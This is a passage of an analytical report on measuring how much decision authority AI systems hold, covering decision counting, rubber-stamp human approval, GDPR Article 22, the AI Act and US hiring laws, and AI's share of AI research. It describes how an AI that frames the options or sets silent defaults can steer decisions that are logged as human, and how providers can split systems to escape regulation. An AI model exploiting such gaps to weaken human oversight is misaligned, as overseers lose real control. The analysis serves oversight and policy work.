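true human involvement = (measured involvement − e) ÷ (1 − e)

If e were 10%, the true figure behind the measured 73% would be 70%, and if e were 25%, it would be 64%. Anyone publishing such a measure could estimate e from a sample of records where the answer is known.

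A constant error still lets a measurer see the direction of a trend, but an improving classifier can create a false one. If true involvement stayed at 64% while a new model reduced e from 25% to 10%, measured involvement would fall from 73% to about 68%. People would appear to be supervising AI less, when the classifier had only become better at detecting when they weren't involved. The remedy is to classify the same records with both the old and the new model whenever the classifier changes, as Appel and colleagues did in August 2025, and to publish both results.

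## Counting decisions instead of tasks

Counting decisions reflects authority better than counting turns or tool calls, because a single turn can contain several important choices or none. But software doesn't log decisions the way it logs tool calls, so a measurer has to work out where each decision occurred and who made it.

### Identifying a decision

A decision requires real alternatives, so decisions can be found at points where the work could have gone differently. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a way to find them in AI agents that pass some of their choices to a separate component called Jev. The researchers searched each agent's procedures and rules for selections from a limited set of options and for assessments, such as whether to accept a result. They define ten points where such decisions can occur across planning, execution, feedback and control. For each decision,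 they specify what triggers it (a request from the agent, a move to the next stage or a failure), what information Jev receives, and how its answer changes what the agent does.

The retailer's refund decision has all of these features. A claim triggers it, the decider sees the order and the policy, and the answer determines whether the retailer pays the refund.

A decision also has work before and after it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice. A system can automate each of them to a different degree. Sorting the eight steps of a refund claim in this way gives the following shares for AI:

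| Function | Steps | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Look up the order and the customer | 100% | 100% |
| Analysing it | Classify the claim, check the policy | 100% | 100% |
| Choosing | Decide | 0% | 90% |
| Acting | Reply, pay, record | 67% | 97% |

Across all eight steps, AI's share rises from 75% in arrangement A to 97.5% in arrangement B. The separate shares show that nearly all of the change is in who decides and who pays. The combined share alone makes it look like a moderate increase in something AI was already mostly doing.

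Human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. For example, an experienced employee might decide a claim at a glance and look up the order afterwards to confirm it. This is a serious weakness in a model meant to predict how people will work with a machine. It matters less if the aim is only to know which functions AI performs, provided the records show each function separately.

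### Formal and real authority

It is often harder to tell who made a decision than to identify the decision itself. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A subordinate who knows more than the boss can have real authority without formal authority. The boss can overrule the subordinate's proposal, but a boss who hasn't looked into it may do better to accept it than to choose an alternative blindly, as long as the two want roughly the same things.

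Overload and urgency make this more likely. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only once the document is finished, and then usually have to approve it. Employees who supervise AI can end up in the same position. Wilmers and colleagues found that non-technical staff at Anthropic would need half the working week to read their agents' output, which is a clear case of overload.

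The theory is about people, who enjoy perks and dislike effort, so its conclusions about when a boss should delegate may not apply to software. The distinction still applies, because it only requires that the adviser know more than the person who approves the advice.

Sometimes a person and an AI make a decision together. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), two researchers went through transcripts line by line and attributed each passage to the participant, to a chatbot called Day or to both. If the participant only acknowledged one of Day's suggestions, they credited the chatbot alone. If the participant acted on it, such as by going to a bookstore Day had recommended, they added one code for human execution and another for joint agency. A classifier with only two labels, human and AI, would have to credit the whole trip to one of them.

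### Planning and execution in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic used two labels in its June 2026 study of Claude Code, which covered about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read each transcript and worked in three steps:

1. **Listing.** It listed all the meaningful decisions in the session.
2. **Sorting.** It sorted them into planning and execution decisions.
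3. **Attributing.** It attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions in a session.

Combining the two averages into an overall share requires knowing how many decisions of each kind there were. If every session had equal numbers of planning and execution decisions, users would make 45% of all decisions. With four execution decisions for each planning decision, they would make 30%. It is better to report the two averages separately, because the planning share then doesn't depend on how many file edits and commands the classifier lists.

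The averages also give every session equal weight, regardless of how many decisions it contains. Suppose one session is a small correction whose only planning decision is the user's request, and another is a large feature with 20 planning decisions, of which the user makes 12. The user's shares are 100% and 60%, which average 80%, but the user made only 13 of the 21 decisions, or 62%. Developers interviewed for *Waypoint* (2026) often sent small changes straight to an agent and planned more carefully for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components. A change in the mix of jobs could therefore change the average planning share.

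Anthropic compared these shares with the number of actions Claude took per turn, which averaged around ten. Claude took about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions itself. So Claude does more between messages when it has more control, but the number of actions only doubles even though control is divided very differently in the two cases.

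The user's expertise makes a similar difference. A typical prompt led to about five actions in sessions with novices and 12 in sessions with experts. Much of that gap reflects other differences between the sessions, such as the type and value of the work. With these held constant, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from the bottom to the top. If actions per turn rise, users may be handing over more of the planning, or they may have become better at explaining what they want. Distinguishing between these explanations requires identifying whether the user or the AI made each decision.

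The reliability of that attribution is less certain. In a validation appendix, Anthropic reports checking its classifiers against automatic records, which moved in the expected directions, and against a strong reference model, which agreed with them on the majority of sessions. It didn't use human labels as the correct answers because the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. Agreement on a majority is a modest standard, and two models can make the same mistake. For instance, both might credit the user with a planning decision whenever the user picks one of several approaches Claude suggested. Claude often stops to offer such a choice, so part of the users' 70% may be choices among Claude's own suggestions.

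The study also excludes non-interactive use, in which Claude runs without a person exchanging messages with it. Anthropic calls this "a substantial share of activity". If it made up a third of all sessions and Claude made every planning decision in those sessions, the users' average share across all sessions would be 47%, not 70%. That may be too low, since someone had to set up each run and probably made some planning decisions then. Still, if companies moved more work into unattended runs, the figure for interactive sessions could stay at 70% while people made a shrinking share of all planning decisions.

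### Leading the work and dividing it up

Surveys can also separate these forms of control if they include questions about each one. Wheeler and colleagues had 289 respondents each rate nine scenarios. For each scenario, respondents answered separate questions about how much of the task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it, how much collaboration the task needed, and how far the AI should take the lead if a person and an AI did it as a team. People who wanted AI to lead also tended to want more automation, but a respondent could still say they would let AI do all the work of planning a holiday and want to direct it themselves.

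None of the ratings covered who gets the final say. The evidence on that comes from a written question about how people would like the AI to do the task. Only respondents willing to give the AI some of the work could answer it. In 48.0% of the usable answers, the respondent asked the AI to do the task or produce the result itself. In 66.2%, they asked for help or collaboration, and many answers did both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or make the final decision. Other respondents may also have wanted that right, since people who take it for granted have little reason to mention it. Researchers who want to measure authority therefore have to ask who gets the final say.

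Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, propose treating the power to split and start tasks as authority in itself. They distinguish it from the authority to carry out a task and from the authority to reorganise the collaboration, for example by changing who takes part. Their five levels add these powers in order:

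| Level | Carry out tasks | Split and start tasks | Reorganise the collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: passive tool | No | No | No |
| 1: suggestive assistant | Suggestions only | No | No |
| 2: delegated executor | Yes | No | No |
| 3: proactive actor | Yes | Within its assigned work | No |
| 4: autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The retailer's AI system is at level 2 when it handles small claims in arrangement B. It would reach level 3 if the retailer let it start an investigation into a suspicious claim and divide the work among other AI agents. Level 3 adds both permissions at once, so the scale has no level for a system with only one of them. An overseer could record the two separately.

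A system with this kind of authority to split tasks also creates the units that a task count uses. If the AI divides its investigation into 20 parts and does them all, its share of tasks goes up, even though the retailer has delegated the same investigation. Counting the split as one planning decision avoids this problem.

Hasan and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an example but haven't yet tested it on a range of projects. In the example, two agents in a requirements tool rise from level 1 to level 2 when they stop making suggestions about a document and start producing rankings that feed directly into the result. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* presents a compatible view based on supply chains. As its levels rise, AI takes primary responsibility first for execution, then for forming tasks, then for breaking down goals and finally for interpreting them, while people own the goals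 throughout. By both accounts, a log that shows only who completed each task omits the more important fact of who thought of it.

### Steps, decisions and money in the refund example

Arrangement B shows how far apart the possible measures can be. AI does everything except decide and pay the 100 larger claims:

| What the retailer counts | AI | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 7,800 | 8,000 | 97.5% |
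| Refund decisions | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Money at stake in those decisions | $18,000 | $58,000 | 31% |

In arrangement A, AI does 75% of the steps but makes none of the decisions, so the two decision measures are better at showing whether authority has passed to AI. For arrangement B, the choice between them depends on the question. The 90% is how often customers get an answer that no employee has considered, and the 31% is the share of the money that AI controls.

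### When people approve the AI's advice

Now suppose the AI system also recommends a decision on each of the 100 larger claims. An employee still has to approve or reject each recommendation before any money is paid. Over a month, the employee agrees with the AI 98 times.

AI still formally makes 90% of the decisions. If the retailer credited AI with every claim where its recommendation prevailed, the share would be 99.8% by count and 98.6% by money, assuming claims of average size. Neither calculation shows who controlled the result, because a careful employee and a careless one could both agree with AI 98 times.

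Aghion and Tirole's theory explains why. Let r be the share of claims that the employee looks into closely enough to form an independent view, and m the share in which the AI's advice matches what the employee would choose. The employee overrules the AI only after looking into a claim and disagreeing, and approves everything else. Then:

agreement = 1 − r × (1 − m)

Many combinations of r and m give 98%. In the next table, the AI has real authority over any claim that the employee approves without looking into it, and m is the same whether or not the employee looks into the claim.

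| Larger claims the employee looks into | Advice matches the employee's own choice | Agreements | AI's real share of all 1,000 decisions | AI's real share of the money | Approved claims the employee would have decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 98 | 90% | 31% | 0 |
| 50 | 96% | 98 | 95% | 66% | 2 |
| 10 | 80% | 98 | 99% | 93% | 18 |

In the top row, the AI gives good advice to someone who would have reached nearly all the same conclusions without it. In the bottom row, it gives much worse advice, but the employee looks into so few claims that they accept most of the bad recommendations. On these assumptions, the agreement rate shows only that the employee looked into at least two claims.

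To learn more, the retailer would need evidence about r. It could record whether the employee opened the customer's file, or ask for the employee's own decision on some claims before showing the AI's. It could also plant errors in the advice and count how many the employee catches. Time spent on a claim is weaker evidence, since a person can leave a file open without reading it.

The employee also needs a real opportunity to disagree. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, count approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. Without these conditions, they warn, approval may become a formality that leaves a person responsible for results they had no means to control. They add that supplying explanations or confidence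 scores has not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together. A measurer should record whether a person approved a decision separately from whether they looked into it.

### One policy, a thousand claims

The retailer's managers also decide the refund policy, which governs every claim. If they set it once a month and the retailer counts that decision, AI's share of decisions falls only from 90% to 89.9% (900 of 1,001), even though the policy is the most influential decision of the month.

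Suppose the retailer then lets its AI system set the policy too, and the system cuts the period for claiming a refund from 30 days to 14. AI now makes 901 of the 1,001 decisions, up from 900. Its share has barely changed, but employees must now apply the AI's policy even to the claims reserved for them.

Weighting decisions by money doesn't fix this, because it would count the same $58,000 twice, once for the policy and once across the individual claims. Reporting planning and execution decisions separately, as Anthropic does, is simpler. AI's share of execution decisions stays at 90%, and its share of planning decisions goes from 0% to 100% if the policy is the only planning decision.

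A strict policy can also mean that some of the later choices aren't decisions. Suppose it requires a refund whenever the courier confirms that a parcel worth less than $50 is lost, and 600 of the 900 small claims meet this condition. The AI has no real alternative in those cases. Without them, it decides 300 of the remaining 400 claims, or 75%. A retailer could reasonably count them because the AI might apply the rule wrongly, but the retailer should use the same method every month. Otherwise, a tighter policy could look as if authority had returned to employees.

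Something similar happens inside AI agents. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) describes an agent that plays bargaining and persuasion games and revises its own workflow between rounds of play. The workflow can use ordinary code, statistical models or calls to a language model. Early on, a language model acting as a judge chose about one in eleven of the agent's actions other than messages. The agent then turned those choices into fixed rules. After the 90th revision, the judge hardly ever chose an action and code made nearly all the final decisions, even though the workflow still included modules for calling a language model.

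Counting modules would therefore exaggerate the language model's role during play. The choices built into the rules would be missed if only decisions during play were counted. An overseer who saw the judge's share of decisions fall almost to zero might conclude that AI had lost authority, even though the agent had already settled the same questions.

### Splitting decisions into smaller ones

One objection to counting decisions is that a measurer can split them as freely as tasks. A refund decision could become four decisions: whether the claim is genuine, whether the policy covers it, how much to pay, and whether to pay in cash or vouchers. If the log has four entries for each refund the AI decides but only one for each refund an employee decides, the AI's share in arrangement B rises from 90% to 97% (3,600 of 3,700).

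The objection is correct, but a decision has a natural stopping point that a task lacks. The retailer can count one decision for each result that takes effect, which here is a payment or a refusal. AI then decides 900 of the 1,000 claims, however many judgements go into each result. If the smaller judgements matter, the retailer can set a fixed list of them and report AI's share of each. Adding a fifth judgement to the list would add a fifth figure without changing the other four.

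Decisions are harder to count in software projects, because a large project has no single result like a payment. Anthropic's classifier has to pick out the "meaningful" decisions, and a different threshold could change the shares. Zheng, Pan and Lan recommend enough detail to distinguish the consequential judgements, but not so much that different arrangements become hard to compare. Measurers who follow this advice could still disagree about any single figure. A trend is more reliable if the measurer applies the same threshold throughout, to both people and AI.

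### Framing the options

Zheng, Pan and Lan point out that someone who controls which alternatives or evidence a decider sees can influence the decision without any right to approve it. Aghion and Tirole's theory allows for the same influence, because the subordinate chooses which findings to pass on to the boss. In the refund example, the AI could offer the employee only a full refund or a refusal, leaving out the replacement that the customer asked for, and the choice would still be recorded as a human decision.

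Counting the framing as a separate decision is part of the answer. The four functions help because they put the choice of evidence and options under gathering and analysing information, where AI's share is already 100% in both arrangements. The retailer could also record which options the employee saw and how often they chose something else. If employees never choose an option outside the AI's list across hundreds of varied claims, the AI may have more influence than the approvals indicate.

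The AI may also have made a good list, and an option that neither it nor the employee thought of leaves no record. When AI prepares the choices, a count of human decisions is therefore best read as an upper limit on human control. The same problem arises when people prepare decisions for one another, so it isn't a reason to go back to counting tasks, which would record even less about who chose the options.

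### Defaults that leave no trace

Sometimes nobody recognizes that a choice has been made. Suppose the retailer's policy doesn't mention parcels with missing tracking data, and the AI system treats them all as delivered. Nobody discussed this, and the log contains only the resulting refusals, so a classifier that reads the log may not list a decision.

Some evidence suggests that such gaps are common in long AI runs. *Atlas* (2026) reports interviews with 12 scientists and engineers who used coding agents nearly every day, with runs lasting from under half an hour to over 19 hours. They said their written plans did not fully specify the choices the agents made during the runs. One had asked an agent to create a session history with clickable decision points for returning to earlier moments in the run. Twelve heavy users are too few to show how often this happens, but the problem is likely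 to grow as runs get longer.

A count of decisions will therefore tend to miss some that AI made. The planning share may also be wrong, since a silent default can determine what counts as finished. Reviewers can find some of these missed decisions by comparing the finished work with the plan and listing the points where a different result would have fitted the plan equally well. They can also run the same job several times, because substantive differences between the results show where the plan left something open. Repeated runs won't reveal a default that the AI applies every time, such as the one about tracking data, so the comparison with the plan is the more important check.

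### Stakes

A count gives a $20 refund the same weight as a $400 one. This matters mainly because organisations tend to hand over routine, reversible decisions first. Zheng, Pan and Lan recommend this approach, with stronger authorisation for actions that are costly, risky or hard to undo. An organisation that follows such advice will usually have a higher AI share by count than by value, as the retailer does with 90% and 31%.

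Weighting by money helps, but one large case can dominate the total. If employees decided one more claim, for $50,000, AI's share of the money would fall from 31% to 17% that month, even though what the AI was allowed to do hadn't changed. Reporting AI's share separately for each range of claim amounts avoids this. In arrangement B, AI decides 100% of the claims under $50 and none of the rest, and an unusually large claim wouldn't change either figure.

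Many decisions don't involve a sum of money, and when they do, the sum can be a poor guide to the harm. A customer who needs $20 may suffer more from a wrong refusal than the retailer does from a wrong payment of $400. Bands can use other features, such as whether anyone can reverse the decision and whom it affects. Setting the bands takes judgement, but outsiders can inspect that judgement because they can see which decisions are in each band and move the boundaries themselves.

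## Where the law separates preparing a decision from making it

Some privacy and AI laws apply only when software makes a decision about a person or influences that decision enough. An organisation can split the process by having software do the analysis and an employee approve the result, or by buying the analysis from another company. It may then avoid legal duties that would have applied if it had not split the process.

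### Credit scores and Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or a similarly significant effect on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that uses automated decisions must tell people so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

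Article 22 doesn't explain where a decision begins. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled this question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. SCHUFA uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether someone will repay a loan. According to the judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

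The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

The CJEU said that producing the score was itself an automated decision, provided the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its explanatory introduction uses the word broadly, and the court concluded that it could include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", even though a different company sent the refusal.

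The court was also concerned that counting the score only as preparation would leave a gap in legal protection. The lender would be making the decision, but it generally didn't have the information needed to explain the logic behind the score. SCHUFA had that information but would have no duty to provide it because it hadn't made a decision, so neither company would have had to satisfy OQ's right to an explanation. The restrictions on automated decisions wouldn't have applied to SCHUFA's scoring either. The court closed this gap by treating the score as the decision, which made SCHUFA's scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied.

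The ruling works well against splitting a decision between two companies, but whether it applies depends on what the lender does with the score. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), it is less clear that a score is a decision at all, and the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and ordinary information at another.

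The evidence for that description is also incomplete because, as with the refund recommendations, a high rate of agreement with the score isn't enough to tell whether a bank's staff had real or only formal authority. It is still a reasonable warning sign, and a bank whose staff do look into applications could keep records to prove that they do.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a bill to change several digital laws, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the bill would no longer treat Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped this change. The GDPR amendments were still in a separate legislative process in July 2026,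 according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). That month, the EU passed the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act and two other regulations but not the GDPR.

### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

The AI Act explicitly distinguishes preparing a decision from making it. It classifies AI systems for certain uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, as *high-risk*. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data and keep technical documentation, among other duties.

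Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which includes the July amendments, requires the system to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already completed;
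- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment.

A system that profiles people doesn't qualify for the exemption. *Profiling* means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their reliability or performance at work.

The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasoning before selling the system, show that documentation to national authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping registration for exempt systems, but Parliament and the Council kept a simpler version of the requirement. A company that treats its product as mere preparation must therefore leave a record, which helps authorities oversee these exemptions.

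The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret the exemption narrowly. A system that detects duplicate documents performs a narrow procedural task, but one that ranks documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful" does not, because it affects how people assess the case. Finding the relevant laws for an official's decision on benefits counts as preparation, but recommending an outcome does not. Having a person approve the results isn't enough to make a system exempt.

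The guidelines were still a draft in July. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation. The duties for recruitment and the other listed uses don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

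### A hiring system, whole and in parts

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. An AI system converts their CVs to a standard format, removes duplicates, scores each applicant's suitability and lists the 20 with the highest scores. A recruiter reads those 20 CVs and chooses whom to interview. The other 380 applicants receive a rejection.

This is high-risk when assessed as a single system, because its purpose is recruitment. Scoring people's suitability from their CVs is profiling, so no exemption is available, even though a recruiter makes the final choice.

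Now suppose the provider divides the system into four products and assesses each one separately:

| Product | Assessed alone | Assessed as part of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Convert CVs | Probably exempt (narrow procedural task) | High-risk |
| Remove duplicates | Probably exempt (narrow procedural task) | High-risk |
| Score applicants | High-risk (profiling) | High-risk |
| List the top 20 | Arguably exempt (only sorts numbers) | High-risk |

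If several AI systems, including AI agents working together, materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission's draft guidelines treat them as one system. Otherwise, three of the four products might fall outside the rules, although the applicants go through the same process. A part can still be exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't feed into results that influence the decision.

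The status of the CV converter therefore depends on what the employer connects it to. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system that organises information in CVs so recruiters can search them. Such a system can be exempt, but it would lose its exemption if it supplied the CVs to the scoring system.

A more determined provider could also divide the scoring. Ten small AI systems might each check a CV for one fact, such as a nursing licence or five years' experience. An ordinary spreadsheet could then add up the answers to give each applicant a suitability score, and list the 20 highest scorers. Each AI system only extracts a fact, which looks like a narrow procedural task, and none of them evaluates an applicant. The spreadsheet does the ranking, but it probably isn't an AI system under the Act. According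 to the Commission's draft, not all software or automated decision-making is.

The whole-system approach would probably still make this arrangement high-risk, because the ten checks together determine who gets shortlisted. But only the non-binding draft states that approach explicitly. A court could reach the same result from Article 6(3)'s phrase about "materially influencing" a decision, though a provider could argue that each of its products meets one of the four conditions. If the employer bought the ten checks from different companies and combined them itself, it might take on a provider's duties by giving the checks a new, high-risk purpose.

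For the same process, Article 22 instead depends on whether a person decided each application. The right it grants belongs to individuals, so the relevant count is applicants rather than hiring rounds. A person made the final choice in every round, but software alone rejected 380 of the 400 applicants, or 95%. The GDPR's introduction gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision.

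### New York City: assisting or replacing discretion

American rules on automated decisions often depend on how much software contributes to a person's judgement. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers hiring and promotion tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, a summary of the audit is public and applicants have received certain notices, as Windels Marx's *Navigating the Legal Landscape of AI Hiring Tools* (2023) explains. The city's detailed rules took effect on 5 July 2023.

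The law's wording sounds broad, but the rules narrow it. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a tool substantially assists or replaces discretion only if the employer:

- relies on its output alone;
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses its output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's decision.

An employer can easily defeat the weight test by splitting an AI score in two. Suppose a recruiter reads all 400 CVs, and each applicant's total combines an AI suitability score (40%), the recruiter's own rating (35%) and a hand-marked test (25%). The AI score has the most weight, so the law applies. The employer then replaces it with two AI scores, one for skills and one for experience, each worth 20%. If the two average to the old score, every applicant gets the same total as before. But the recruiter's rating now has the most weight, so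 neither AI score meets the weight test. A regulator could object that the two scores are really one output, but the rule as Perkins Coie describes it has no criterion for when to combine them.

The weight test also makes compliance hard to check from outside. An employer that hasn't published an audit may be breaking the law, or it may have concluded that its AI score counts for less than another criterion, so the law doesn't apply. Outsiders would need the employer's weights to know which is true, and the public sees the audit summary and notices only when the employer accepts that the law applies.

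### California: whether a person was really involved

California's rules on *automated decision-making technology* became narrower as they were drafted. In 2023 the state's privacy regulator proposed covering systems that help people decide "in whole or in part", according to the National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*. A draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) still covered a score that a human reviewer used as "a primary factor". The final version covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Under the definition quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), technology meets this test only if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement.

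The final rules set a standard for that involvement. According to the law firm Kegler Brown, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output and must analyse it along with any other relevant information, among other requirements. An employee who clicks "approve" without looking at anything else therefore doesn't meet the standard.

The rules apply to significant decisions, which include providing or denying employment, housing, loans and healthcare. Businesses must notify people before using the technology, give them the right to opt out and carry out risk assessments (Fisher Phillips, *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*). In 2025, while the rules were awaiting final approval, the National Law Review reported that businesses would have to comply with the part on automated decisions by 1 January 2027.

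California's wording handles the ten small checks better than the AI Act's does. It covers any technology that processes personal information and uses computation, so it includes the spreadsheet. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed references to AI from the rules, explaining that the rules protect privacy regardless of the technology. Dividing the software further doesn't help the employer, because the test is what the human reviewer did.

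A recruiter who spent ten seconds on each of the 400 CVs would finish in 67 minutes and could claim to have reviewed them all. Without a record of what the recruiter looked at, a regulator would struggle to show that this wasn't real analysis. The rules also don't cover an employer whose recruiter reviews the CVs carefully but gives the AI score far more weight than anything else. The 2024 draft would have covered that employer.

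### Which wordings survive a split

The next table applies the four rules to three versions of the hiring process. It assumes that all four could apply to the employer or its supplier, and that the AI Act's high-risk duties are in force.

| Arrangement | Article 22 after SCHUFA | AI Act | New York City | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects 380 applicants whose CVs nobody reads | Covered | High-risk | Covered | Covered |
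| A recruiter reads every CV, and one AI score counts for 40% | Covered if the score largely determines the result | High-risk | Covered | Not covered if the review is genuine |
| The same, with two AI scores of 20% each | Covered if the scores largely determine the result | High-risk | Probably not covered | Not covered if the review is genuine |

New York City's wording is the least robust, because the result changes between the second and third rows even though every applicant's total stays the same. Employers choose how many criteria to use, so a test that compares criteria one by one lets them determine the result. Adding up the weights of all the automated scores before comparing the sum with the rest would fix this particular problem.

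The AI Act's profiling exception is less affected by splitting, because each of the two smaller scores still evaluates a person and is therefore high-risk by itself. Whether the exception applies is less certain when the parts only extract facts and the evaluation happens elsewhere, so the Commission's whole-system approach is important in those cases.

The SCHUFA test and California's both depend on how people use the output, so an employer gains little by splitting up the software. The tests differ when a recruiter studies every application but nearly always follows the score. The score could count as the decision under the SCHUFA test, while the recruiter's involvement would be enough under California's. Applying either test requires evidence that a description of the software can't provide, such as which applications a person examined and how often they departed from the score.

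## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

AI companies now use AI to help build their next models. Overseers watch this work closely because AI that speeds up its own development could improve faster than people can test it, and because the people in charge may understand less of what they approve. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures on how much of this work AI does, and Anthropic's figures alone range from 0% to more than 90%.

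### A task list for AI research

O\*NET has no separate occupation for researchers at leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes "Computer and Information Research Scientists" as the nearest match. That occupation has 15 tasks, and the first is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost everything an AI engineer does. Writing code, fixing a failed training run and choosing the next experiment all fit it, so a score for that task couldn't show which of them AI had taken over. The broad wording is understandable in a list that covers the whole American economy.

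Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list, based on earlier research and brainstorming. It has more than sixty tasks in six phases, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes like this:

| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users |
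| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, work from outside |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

Each phase is divided into subcategories of tasks. The "Run" phase, for example, covers monitoring runs, keeping large computer clusters working and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by the stages of a model's development instead, but tasks such as writing experiment code would then have appeared under several stages.

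It also rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1: marginal | Occasional look-ups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as they did before |
| 2: assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the directing and review everything |
| 3: collaborates | Large parts of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the parts together |
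| 4: leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5: autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its ratings subjective and invites corrections. The scale also combines how much work AI does with how much control people keep. An AI system that does a task perfectly rates only 4 if a person has to approve the result, but would rate 5 for the same work if the company dropped that requirement. The lower ratings differ mostly in how much of the work AI does, while moving from 4 to 5 transfers formal authority.

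### How the splitting rule affects the total

Epoch AI split a task into smaller ones if it thought AI would plausibly automate parts of the task at very different times.

The way work is split into tasks changes any figure for the share of tasks automated. Suppose the only task on a list is carrying out an experiment. AI writes the code and monitors the run, while a researcher chooses the experiment and interprets the result. The task might rate 3, which doesn't count as AI-led, so AI leads 0% of the list. Epoch AI's rule would split the work into four tasks, and AI would lead two of them, or 50%.

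The rule helps when work is classified using a cut-off such as "AI leads". If AI becomes able to do all the parts of a task at about the same time, it will usually do either most of the task or very little of it, so the cut-off misclassifies less of the work.

But the rule also makes the list depend on a forecast. Its writers have to guess which parts AI will automate first, and they leave a large area of work as a single task if they expect AI to take it over all at once. Epoch AI went into more detail on tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to use a training method on a larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI will manage them. This gives taste more weight in the total if every task counts equally.

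Suppose AI leads six of ten tasks, and two of the other four depend on taste. The next table shows what happens if the list's writers split each of those two tasks into three, and AI later learns to lead all the work that needs taste.

| List | AI's share before | AI's share after |
|---|---|---|
| Taste tasks left whole | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Taste tasks split into three | 6 of 14 (43%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |

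AI gains 20 percentage points on the first list and 43 on the second, although the change in the work is the same. Dividing each original task's weight among its three parts would remove the difference.

The list will also need revision as the work changes. Epoch AI points out that AI systems might not need to do some of the listed tasks, such as writing a memo of key findings, if they can inform each other in another way. Meanwhile, Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's employees have taken on new "meta-work", such as building tools to see what their agents are doing.

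### Why tokens are a poor count of decisions

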